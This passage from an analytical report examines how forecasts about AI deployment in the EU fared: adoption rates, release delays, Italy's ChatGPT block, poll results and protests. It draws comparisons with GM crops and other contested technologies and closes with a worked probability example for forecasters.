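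The share of firms using AI varies widely across the EU. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025) reports that 42.0% of firms use AI in Denmark, 37.8% in Finland and 35.0% in Sweden, compared with 5.2% in Romania, 8.4% in Poland and 8.5% in Bulgaria. Denmark's share rose by 14.5 percentage points in one year. The same AI Act applies to all six countries, so it can't explain the eightfold difference between Denmark and Romania.

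### Threats to leave

In May 2023, while the Parliament was preparing its version of the Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply, but that "if we can't comply we will cease operating". He worried that the draft might treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-4 as high-risk. Two days later, after criticism from European politicians, he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave.

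OpenAI has stayed in the EU, opened several offices there, and in 2025 signed the Commission's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Altman's warning was a conditional forecast whose condition was never met, because the final law put general-purpose models under separate, lighter rules. The warning was also a negotiating move. Legislators who took it as a prediction would have been misled, but it may have helped bring about the rules that let the company stay.

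Others gave similar warnings but did not say when they expected them to come true. In June 2023 more than 150 executives of European companies, including Siemens and Renault, signed an open letter saying that the draft AI Act could drive innovative firms abroad and investors away. In the start-up survey of late 2022, 16% of firms were considering moving out of the EU or giving up AI development, but there is no good count of how many did.

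Meta went further with its coming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. In July 2024 it announced that it would not release them in the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. The licences for the models it released that September and in April 2025 excluded people and companies based in the EU, though Europeans could still use finished products that other firms had built with them. Meta also refused to sign the code of practice.

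### How long Europeans waited

AI companies often release new products later in the EU than in the United States. The table shows the delay for some well-known products, in whole months from the first public release in the United States to the first in the EU. The last column gives the law, if any, that the company or a regulator cited.

| Product | United States | European Union | Wait in months | Law cited |
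|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | November 2022 | November 2022 | 0 | – |
| Bard (Google) | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 | data protection |
| Claude chatbot (Anthropic) | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 | – |
| Meta AI | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 | data protection |
| AI Overviews in search (Google) | May 2024 | March 2025 | 10 | – |
| Advanced voice mode in ChatGPT | September 2024 | October 2024 | 1 | – |
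| Apple Intelligence on the iPhone | October 2024 | end of March 2025 | 5 | Digital Markets Act |
| Sora video generator (OpenAI) | December 2024 | February 2025 | 3 | – |
| AI Mode in search (Google) | May 2025 | October 2025 | 5 | – |
| Live translation on AirPods (Apple) | September 2025 | December 2025 | 3 | Digital Markets Act |
| ChatGPT Health (OpenAI) | January 2026 | left out at launch | – | – |

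For the ten products that arrived, the median wait was between four and five months. That overstates the typical wait for frontier AI, because the table over-represents products whose absence made the news. OpenAI released GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5 (August 2025) each on the same day in Europe and the United States, and businesses could often use a model through a developer account before the consumer version arrived.

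The AI Act caused few of these delays, if any. Its rules on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, after eight of the eleven products had reached Europe. Google postponed Bard after the Irish data protection authority, which supervises Google in the EU, said the company had not given it enough information about privacy. In June 2024 the same authority asked Meta not to train its models on Europeans' posts, and Meta put off its assistant. Apple blamed its delay on the Digital Markets Act, a 2022 law that makes the largest platforms open their products to rivals, and European officials accused it of using the law as an excuse. Apple announced in June 2024 that it did not expect to offer Apple Intelligence to EU users that year, which proved right for the iPhone, but Apple was predicting its own decision.

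Release dates also don't show how the EU and American versions of a product differed. Meta's assistant launched in the EU as a text chat in six languages, without the image tools Americans had. A second feature that Apple held back in June 2024, which shows an iPhone's screen on a Mac, was still unavailable in the EU more than a year after its American release.

### Italy's block of ChatGPT

National authorities have sometimes stopped a product already on the market. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It said the company had no legal basis for collecting such data to train its models and did not check users' ages, and it cited a recent leak of users' information. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT in Italy the next day.

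The authority then published a list of demands. OpenAI added an age check, more information about privacy and a form for Europeans to object to the use of their data. It restored the service on 28 April, after four weeks. No other EU country blocked ChatGPT. The authority used much the same power against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025, after the company said European law did not apply to it.

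A forecaster in early April 2023 had some reason to expect other countries to follow Italy in restricting ChatGPT, because the same data protection law applies throughout the EU and other national authorities were looking into the service. But Italy had set conditions that OpenAI could meet with a few weeks of programming, and OpenAI had a strong incentive to meet them.

### Which way the forecasts erred

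| Forecaster and date | Forecast | What has happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mueller, 2021 | AI Act costs €31 billion over five years | no high-risk duty in force by the end of 2025 | far too high |
| Mueller, 2021 | AI investment falls by almost 20% | no way to observe investment without the Act | cannot be checked |
| Commission, 2021 | 5–15% of AI systems high-risk | 18% or more in one sample, under a draft | probably too low |
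| Commission, 2023 | technical standards ready by April 2025 | first one in October 2026 | at least 18 months too early |
| Altman, May 2023 | OpenAI leaves if it cannot comply | lighter rules, and OpenAI stayed | condition not met |
| EU legislators, 2024 | high-risk duties start in 2026 and 2027 | now due in 2027 and 2028 | at least 12 to 16 months too early |
| Apple, June 2024 | no Apple Intelligence for EU users in 2024 | on EU iPhones from the end of March 2025 | right |
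| Commission, July 2024 | 17% of businesses use AI in 2030 | 20% in 2025 | too low |
| Meta, July 2024 | no multimodal models in the EU | EU users excluded by licence in 2024 and 2025 | right for those models |

Forecasters overestimated how quickly the law would take effect and what it would cost by 2025, and the Commission underestimated how fast businesses would take up AI. The Commission was arguing for more public investment when it published its 17% figure, and ITIF was arguing against the law, though neither has the kind of financial stake in the figures that a seed company had.

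None of these forecasters predicted that Europeans would go without frontier AI permanently. Altman came closest, but withdrew the suggestion within two days. Meta's refusal had no end date but covered only one family of models, and its assistant arrived eight months after the announcement. Mueller expected a poorer and slower Europe with fewer AI companies, which is a forecast more about where firms develop AI than about who uses it. That part of the pessimists' case has been more accurate than the rest, since the EU still buys most of its frontier AI from abroad.

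Forecasts about the high-risk rules remain untested because employers, banks and schools will not have to follow them until December 2027. That date could move a second time if the remaining standards are late again.

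## How far the GM record applies to forecasts of AI deployment

Few forecasts about frontier AI in Europe have reached their target dates, so forecasters have to learn from older technologies, and GM crops have one of the most complete records. How much they can learn from it depends mainly on what happens when governments can't agree. If EU governments deadlock, farmers can't plant a new GM crop, but companies can keep selling a chatbot.

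### Differences that matter to a forecaster

| Point | GM crops for planting | Frontier AI services |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | EU authorisation before the first sowing | none before sale for a chatbot, orders and fines afterwards |
| Who gains directly | farmers with a bad pest or weed problem | the person using the service |
| Use when the forecasts appeared | 32,249 ha of maize in Spain in 2003 | about a third of EU residents aged 16 to 74 in 2025 |
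| Control at the border | inspectors can test seed and fields | individuals can get round a block, firms less easily |
| Suppliers | a handful of seed companies | a handful of large companies, plus models that anyone can download |
| Pace of change | 8 to 12 years to develop a crop | new leading models several times a year |

The AI Act lets the Commission order a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, but the Commission would have to make a case against a product that millions of people were already using. Some other AI products, such as medical devices that need an outside check before sale, are closer to GM crops. The GM record is therefore a better guide to forecasts of AI in hospitals than to forecasts of chatbots.

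*Go Mobilize*, a 2023 study for a research programme called the Existential Risk Alliance, compares GM crops and AI directly to assess whether protests could bring about an American-led pause in AI development. It concludes that this was unlikely in the short run, mainly because AI protesters had no allies in government. Its author, who had taken part in AI protests, spent 70 to 80 hours on the history of GM protests and surveyed six historians, but spent only about ten hours on AI.

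In the author's view, the GM protests succeeded partly because national governments could set their own rules. The AI Act gives governments no opt-out for general-purpose models. They still have data protection law, but the author was unsure whether they could use it to go further than the Act. Italy has since partly answered that question by using data protection law against DeepSeek in 2025, as it had against ChatGPT in 2023.

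Blocking software is harder than blocking seed. *Go Mobilize* reports that downloads of VPNs, which make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 400% after Italy banned ChatGPT. Farmers also evade seed bans when they want the crop badly enough, as Brazilian farmers did by planting soybeans smuggled from Argentina. But a hospital or bank is unlikely to buy a service that only works through a VPN, so a long block would cut business use much more than private use.

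GM foods gave shoppers slightly lower prices at best, so refusing them cost shoppers almost nothing. People who use a chatbot for homework or letters would notice losing it. *Go Mobilize* also gives three reasons why boycotts would do little to stop AI companies. The companies were not building their models for short-term profit, AI has too many uses for people to avoid it, and many of the models are free.

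The number of suppliers matters most when one of them leaves. British farmers had no other GM maize to buy when Bayer gave up on its fodder maize in 2004, but Europeans could use rival products when Meta kept its multimodal models out of the EU. A forecast that Europeans will have frontier AI of some kind is therefore much safer than a forecast about one company's model. Delay can also matter more for an AI model, which may already have a successor if it arrives ten months late. Farmers have planted MON810 for more than twenty years, so an approval two years late would still have been valuable.

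### Imported feed, foreign AI and data centres

European farmers feed their animals GM soybeans from Brazil that they are not allowed to grow themselves. Europeans likewise use AI models built by American companies. Forecasts of AI use and AI production in Europe could therefore err in opposite directions, as forecasts of GM feed and GM planting did.

People accept this dependence more easily in practice than in polls. According to The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools* (2026), 82% of EU citizens want to rely less on technology from outside the EU, and 58% would switch to a European provider even if it cost slightly more. In April 2026, YouGov (2026) polled 5,355 adults in France, Germany, Spain, Italy and Poland. When asked to assume that all providers follow EU rules, between 52% and 67% wanted to be free to choose a provider from anywhere, and 21–29% wanted to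 limit the choice to EU firms.

The parallel with feed is imperfect because shoppers can't tell which meat came from animals raised on GM feed, while people generally know when they are using ChatGPT. Their acceptance of foreign AI is therefore better evidence of what they want than their purchases of such meat.

Data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI models, resemble GM fields more than chatbots do. They need local permission, and the neighbours put up with the building while users far away get the service. In November 2026 some 2,000 people marched in Dublin and about 1,300 gathered in Helsinki, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Backlash Spreads Across Europe With Data Center Protests* (2026). The protesters wanted a freeze on new large data centres, according to Euronews' *Protests across Europe to call for freeze on new large data centres* (2026). If they won, Europeans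 could still use AI that runs on computers abroad, much as farmers still import GM feed. Forecasts of European data-centre capacity, unlike forecasts of chatbot use, should therefore allow for local refusal.

### What Europeans tell pollsters

The table gives the main recent polls. The Eurobarometer figures come from The Brussels Times, MaltaToday's *Malta has EU’s highest use of generative AI* and the European Commission's *Children’s protection online is high priority for 92% of Europeans* (2026). The autumn 2025 figures come from YouGov's *Where do Europeans stand on artificial intelligence*, and the sample sizes from YouGov's *European Political Monthly Survey Results* (2025). Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* reports the survey by the polling firm Mandate, and the University of Exeter's *Consistent social divides across Europe about perceptions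 of AI and job security* reports the survey on jobs.

| Poll | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special Eurobarometer 572, early 2026 | 26,494 people in 27 EU countries | should AI be "carefully regulated to ensure safety", even if developers face some constraints? | 80% agree |
| Same poll | same | should AI have as few restrictions as possible, even at some risk to safety? | 15% agree |
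| YouGov, September–October 2025 | seven EU countries, including 1,001 adults in Germany and 1,033 in Romania | are effective regulations more important, "even if this slows down the development of AI", or is free development? | 55–73% regulations, 11–20% free development |
| Mandate | nearly 14,000 people in nine countries | are AI's effects on society already negative? | 35% yes in continental Europe, 46% in Britain, 50% in the US |
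| University of Exeter, with YouGov data | over 11,000 adults in eight European countries | is generative AI an opportunity or a threat for your job? | about a third each for opportunity, threat and both |

Neither question on regulation offered a ban as an answer, so the 80% includes both people who use AI every day and people who want it gone. The table has no question on whether AI should be encouraged, which the GM surveys asked about GM food. The governments that held up GM approvals in 1999 also said they wanted better rules. The EU wrote those rules, but new crops for planting still did not follow. Majority support for regulation is therefore compatible with AI being widely deployed or being held up as GM crops were.

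People's habits are better evidence. Across the EU, 20% of people use generative AI every day in their personal lives, ranging from 13% in Portugal to 38% in Malta, according to MaltaToday. Half of EU citizens never use it at work. In August 2025, between 54% and 71% of people in each of nine Western countries had used AI for personal reasons at some point, according to YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans*.

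Forecasters can't simply reuse the country rankings from the GM polls, because the countries most hostile to AI are not the ones that were most hostile to GM food. In 2010 Britain was more favourable to GM food than any other large EU country, but it is now one of the most negative about AI. Spaniards, by contrast, were relatively relaxed about both, and YouGov found that 49% of them expect AI to bring more benefits than drawbacks.

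Many people have not made up their minds. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, between 41% and 45% gave Mandate a neutral answer or said they didn't know. That offers little reassurance to AI companies, because the largest group in Britain's 2003 poll on GM food was neutral too.

Distrust of AI is strongest at work. CESSDA, a network of social science archives, reports that a clear majority of the European Social Survey's panel, which covered 11 countries in 2024 and 2025, felt uncomfortable with AI in their own working environment. Two thirds of Europeans agree that AI and robots steal people's jobs, according to the European Data Portal, although over 70% think they raise productivity. Employers decide whether staff get AI tools, so a few large ones could slow AI at work without any new law, much as one cautious supermarket chain could take a GM product away from millions of shoppers.

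### Protests against AI

Protests against AI are still small. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful models, counted more than 300 people in London on 28 February 2026 and called it the largest protest ever held specifically about AI (PauseAI (2026)). A march there on 21 November drew around 1,000 people according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills (2026)), but hundreds according to Anadolu Ajansı's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*. Hundreds marched again on 5 December, with the environmental group Extinction Rebellion. In Berlin, about 90 people gathered on 1 November to call for an international agreement, according to PauseAI Deutschland's *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026), which lists 15 local groups in Germany.

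The small size of AI protests is weak evidence that they will fail. *Go Mobilize* found no GM protest in the late 1990s with tens of thousands of people, and a few activists in superhero costumes at Monsanto's offices got plenty of coverage. GM campaigners were also helped by Green parties in several governments, supermarkets that could drop an ingredient within months, and the BSE crisis, which had made people nervous about food. AI campaigners have been building a wider coalition. According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, the February march brought together people worried about safety, jobs, art and democracy. But the coalition still has no equivalent of the supermarkets.

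The groups also want different things. GM campaigners wanted to keep certain crops out of European fields and shops, which European governments could do alone. PauseAI wants companies to stop developing more powerful models, and most of those companies are American. If it succeeded, new models would be delayed everywhere, so it would not create a gap between Europe and America like the one the GM dispute produced.

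### Two views of public distrust

Some people expect distrust to hold AI back. *Why a Top Scientist Thinks AI Could Face a Massive Public Backlash* (Laursen, 2018) reports that the British physicist Jim Al-Khalili warned in September 2018 of a backlash like the one against GM crops. Ngaire Woods, dean of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, made a similar argument in The Manila Times (2026). She thinks distrust leads to stricter regulation and, after a crisis, can derail a whole technology, as it did nuclear power in Germany. She expects public attitudes to matter more as AI spreads, because AI companies need customers, business contracts and permits for data centres.

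*U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) suggests how this could happen. People can't check the science behind AI or GM foods themselves, so they depend on experts, and the paper calls distrust of the institutions behind GM foods a "compelling explanation" for opposition to them. The European polls only partly fit this explanation, because when trust recovered, support for GM food recovered only briefly.

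Woods reports that the share of Americans who thought GM food safe fell to 37% in 2014 and 27% in 2020. Yet farmers in the United States were growing more than 70 million hectares of GM crops by 2018, according to *Go Mobilize*. American distrust was not backed by committee votes or a supermarket boycott, so it barely affected farmers. A forecaster should therefore ask which decisions distrustful people can influence.

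An article in Social Europe takes the opposite view, arguing that continental Europeans use AI, see its benefits and want rules instead of bans, and that a politician who campaigned for a total ban would lose. It reports that 65% of Spaniards use a chatbot every week, compared with 37% of Britons. Maria Alejandra Pinero De Plaza, a health researcher in Australia, also stresses the limits of resistance in *AI is already here* (2026), published on Research Communities by Springer Nature. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, rejects the idea that new technologies are unstoppable. It uses the histories of nuclear weapons, biotechnology and polygraph tests to argue that the public can and must govern AI.

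Use and dislike can also grow together. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that ChatGPT reached a billion monthly users in May 2026 while opinion was worsening, and compares this with social media. It also reports that people tend to be more negative about AI in countries that use it more, whereas in Mandate's survey the British and Americans used AI least and disliked it most. The evidence on whether use makes people like AI is mixed, but the social media comparison suggests that companies can keep their customers without being liked.

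For chatbots, the evidence so far favours the second view, because people already use them and no regulator has to approve them first. Woods's argument is stronger for data centres and for AI at work, where a council or an employer can block something that people would otherwise use.

### Nuclear power, mobile phones and insulin

One technology on one continent is a weak basis for any general rule. Sentience Institute, which used the history of GM food to think about cultured meat, insists that such comparisons must also cover the differences between the technologies. Results can vary a lot from one contested technology to another.

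Nuclear power had the largest forecasting error. In the mid-1970s the International Atomic Energy Agency expected several thousand gigawatts of capacity worldwide by 2000, but the actual figure was about 350. Cost, slower growth in electricity demand and public opposition explain much of the gap. National outcomes differed as much as they did for GM maize. Austria built a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, then voted in 1978 not to switch it on. Germany closed its last three reactors in 2023, while France still gets about two thirds of its electricity from nuclear power. Forecasts of refusal can also fail. After a referendum in 1980, Sweden planned to close all its reactors by 2010, but six are still running.

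Mobile phones, unlike GM crops, spread widely in Europe despite public resistance. By a much-repeated account, the consultancy McKinsey told the American phone company AT&T in the early 1980s to expect about 900,000 users by 2000, when the United States alone had over 100 million. Many Europeans worried about radiation, and residents fought phone masts. In 2000 a British expert group advised that children should use mobile phones only for essential calls. By 2006 the EU had more mobile subscriptions than people. The resistance sometimes delayed networks locally, as in 2019, when the Brussels region halted a 5G trial because of the region's strict radiation limits.

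GM insulin is the most useful comparison, because it used the same basic technology as GM crops. In 1982 regulators in Britain and the United States approved human insulin from engineered bacteria, and engineered microbes now make nearly all the insulin Europeans inject. But the German company Hoechst applied to build an insulin plant in Frankfurt in 1984 and began production only in 1998. It faced local campaigners, a hostile state government and an adverse court ruling. For most of those years, German patients could use GM insulin made abroad.

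In these cases, people were more successful at resisting projects planned near them than products they could use themselves. AI fits this pattern so far, since people have marched against data centres while using chatbots heavily. But the pattern is based on a few famous disputes, and people rarely write histories of technologies that spread without one. It also doesn't account for AI's effect on jobs, since none of the other technologies threatened the work of so many of its own users.

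### How AI forecasting surveys treat regulation

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts ran the largest survey of AI researchers, with 2,778 participants, and deliberately left out regulation. It asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and told participants to "think feasibility, not adoption". The median answer for a 50% chance was 2047. That is a forecast of what AI will be able to do, much as NCFAP estimated where GM crops would be profitable, so it shouldn't be quoted as the date when machines will take over European offices.

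In 2025 the median member of a panel of AI experts regularly polled by the Forecasting Research Institute expected generative AI to assist about 18% of American working hours in 2030. That forecast depends on regulation, cost, skills and what employers want, but the single number doesn't show how much each one matters. The Reading panel's ratings of GM crops had a similar problem, because nobody could tell whether its members had assumed a permissive policy. Organisers could avoid this problem by asking experts to forecast adoption both if the rules stay as they are and if a named rule changes, and to estimate the chance of that change.

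### Rules for a forecaster

Forecasters should first say exactly what outcome would prove them right. The Joint Research Centre's 2003 list did well if authorisation counts as success but badly if only planting does. Counts of firms using AI also vary widely depending on the question asked.

Forecasters should estimate a separate probability for each legal and commercial step, assuming the earlier steps succeed. PG Economics went wrong by treating approval and demand as little more than matters of time. The steps differ for an AI service, so a forecaster should make a new list and ask what happens at each step if nobody makes a decision.

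A forecast for the whole EU can hide large national differences, as it did with Spain's GM maize. An EU average for AI use would mislead a software company planning to open an office in Bucharest, since Romanian firms use AI far less than the average.

Forecasters should state a conditional forecast's condition in the same sentence as its number, because readers will separate the two. A headline writer did this with NCFAP's estimate, and anyone could do it with Sam Altman's warning that OpenAI might leave Europe.

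Two studies that agree may share a source, as NCFAP and PG Economics seem to have done for some crops. Mueller and DIGITALEUROPE may also have shared a source for the €31 billion that both gave as the cost of EU rules on AI.

Who paid for a poll also matters, mainly because the client often chooses the question. The file name of YouGov's April 2026 results includes "BSA", the initials of a trade association for software companies, which suggests that the association commissioned the poll. The answers may be accurate, but the question began with the assumption that every provider follows EU rules, and much of the European argument is about whether they do.

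### A worked example

Suppose an AI company that already sells a chatbot in Europe is expected to launch a new flagship model early in 2027. A forecaster could ask whether the company will release it to paying subscribers in the United States between 1 January and 31 May 2027, and whether an adult subscriber in Germany will be able to use it in the company's own app, without a VPN, within 30 days of that release. The answer will be known by 30 June. A stricter question is whether the German subscriber will also have every feature that Americans got on launch day. All the probabilities in the table are illustrative.

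| Step | The model itself | Every launch feature |
|---|---|---|
| The company releases it in the United States by 31 May | 90% | 90% |
| It offers the same in Germany within 30 days, given the American release | 90% | 45% |
| No authority stops it before the 30 days are up, given the offer | 98% | 98% |
| All three steps | 79% | 40% |
| The last two steps, if the American release happens | 88% | 44% |

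The probability of the second step is high for the model itself because OpenAI released GPT-4 and GPT-5 in Europe on the same day as in the United States. It is much lower for the full set of features because companies have often held back voice, image or search tools in Europe. The third step is close to certain because authorities rarely act that fast. Even Italy blocked ChatGPT only four months after its launch.

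The last two rows are useful for different questions. Someone who wants to know whether Germans will have the model by the end of June needs the 79%. A German business that wants to know how far it will lag behind American competitors needs the 88%, which assumes that the American release happens.

These probabilities would change with the company and the country. For a company with Meta's record of excluding EU users from its model licences, a forecaster might put the second step at 10%, which would make the overall chance about 9%. For Italy, a forecaster might lower the probability of the third step by a few points. The steps also influence each other. If the Commission opened an investigation in the spring, the company might delay its own release, and that delay would count against the second step before any authority had ordered anything.

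Multiplying the illustrative chances of authorisation, national permission and a market for herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape in 2003 gives 10%, before accounting for how many farmers would want the seed. Each step needed the consent of governments or buyers, while the AI release depends mostly on the company's own choice.

The outcome of one question can't show whether 79% was a good forecast. A forecaster would need to answer perhaps twenty such questions, about several companies and countries, and work out the Brier score. Even then, the questions would not be independent tests, because one decision in Brussels could delay several companies' products at once.
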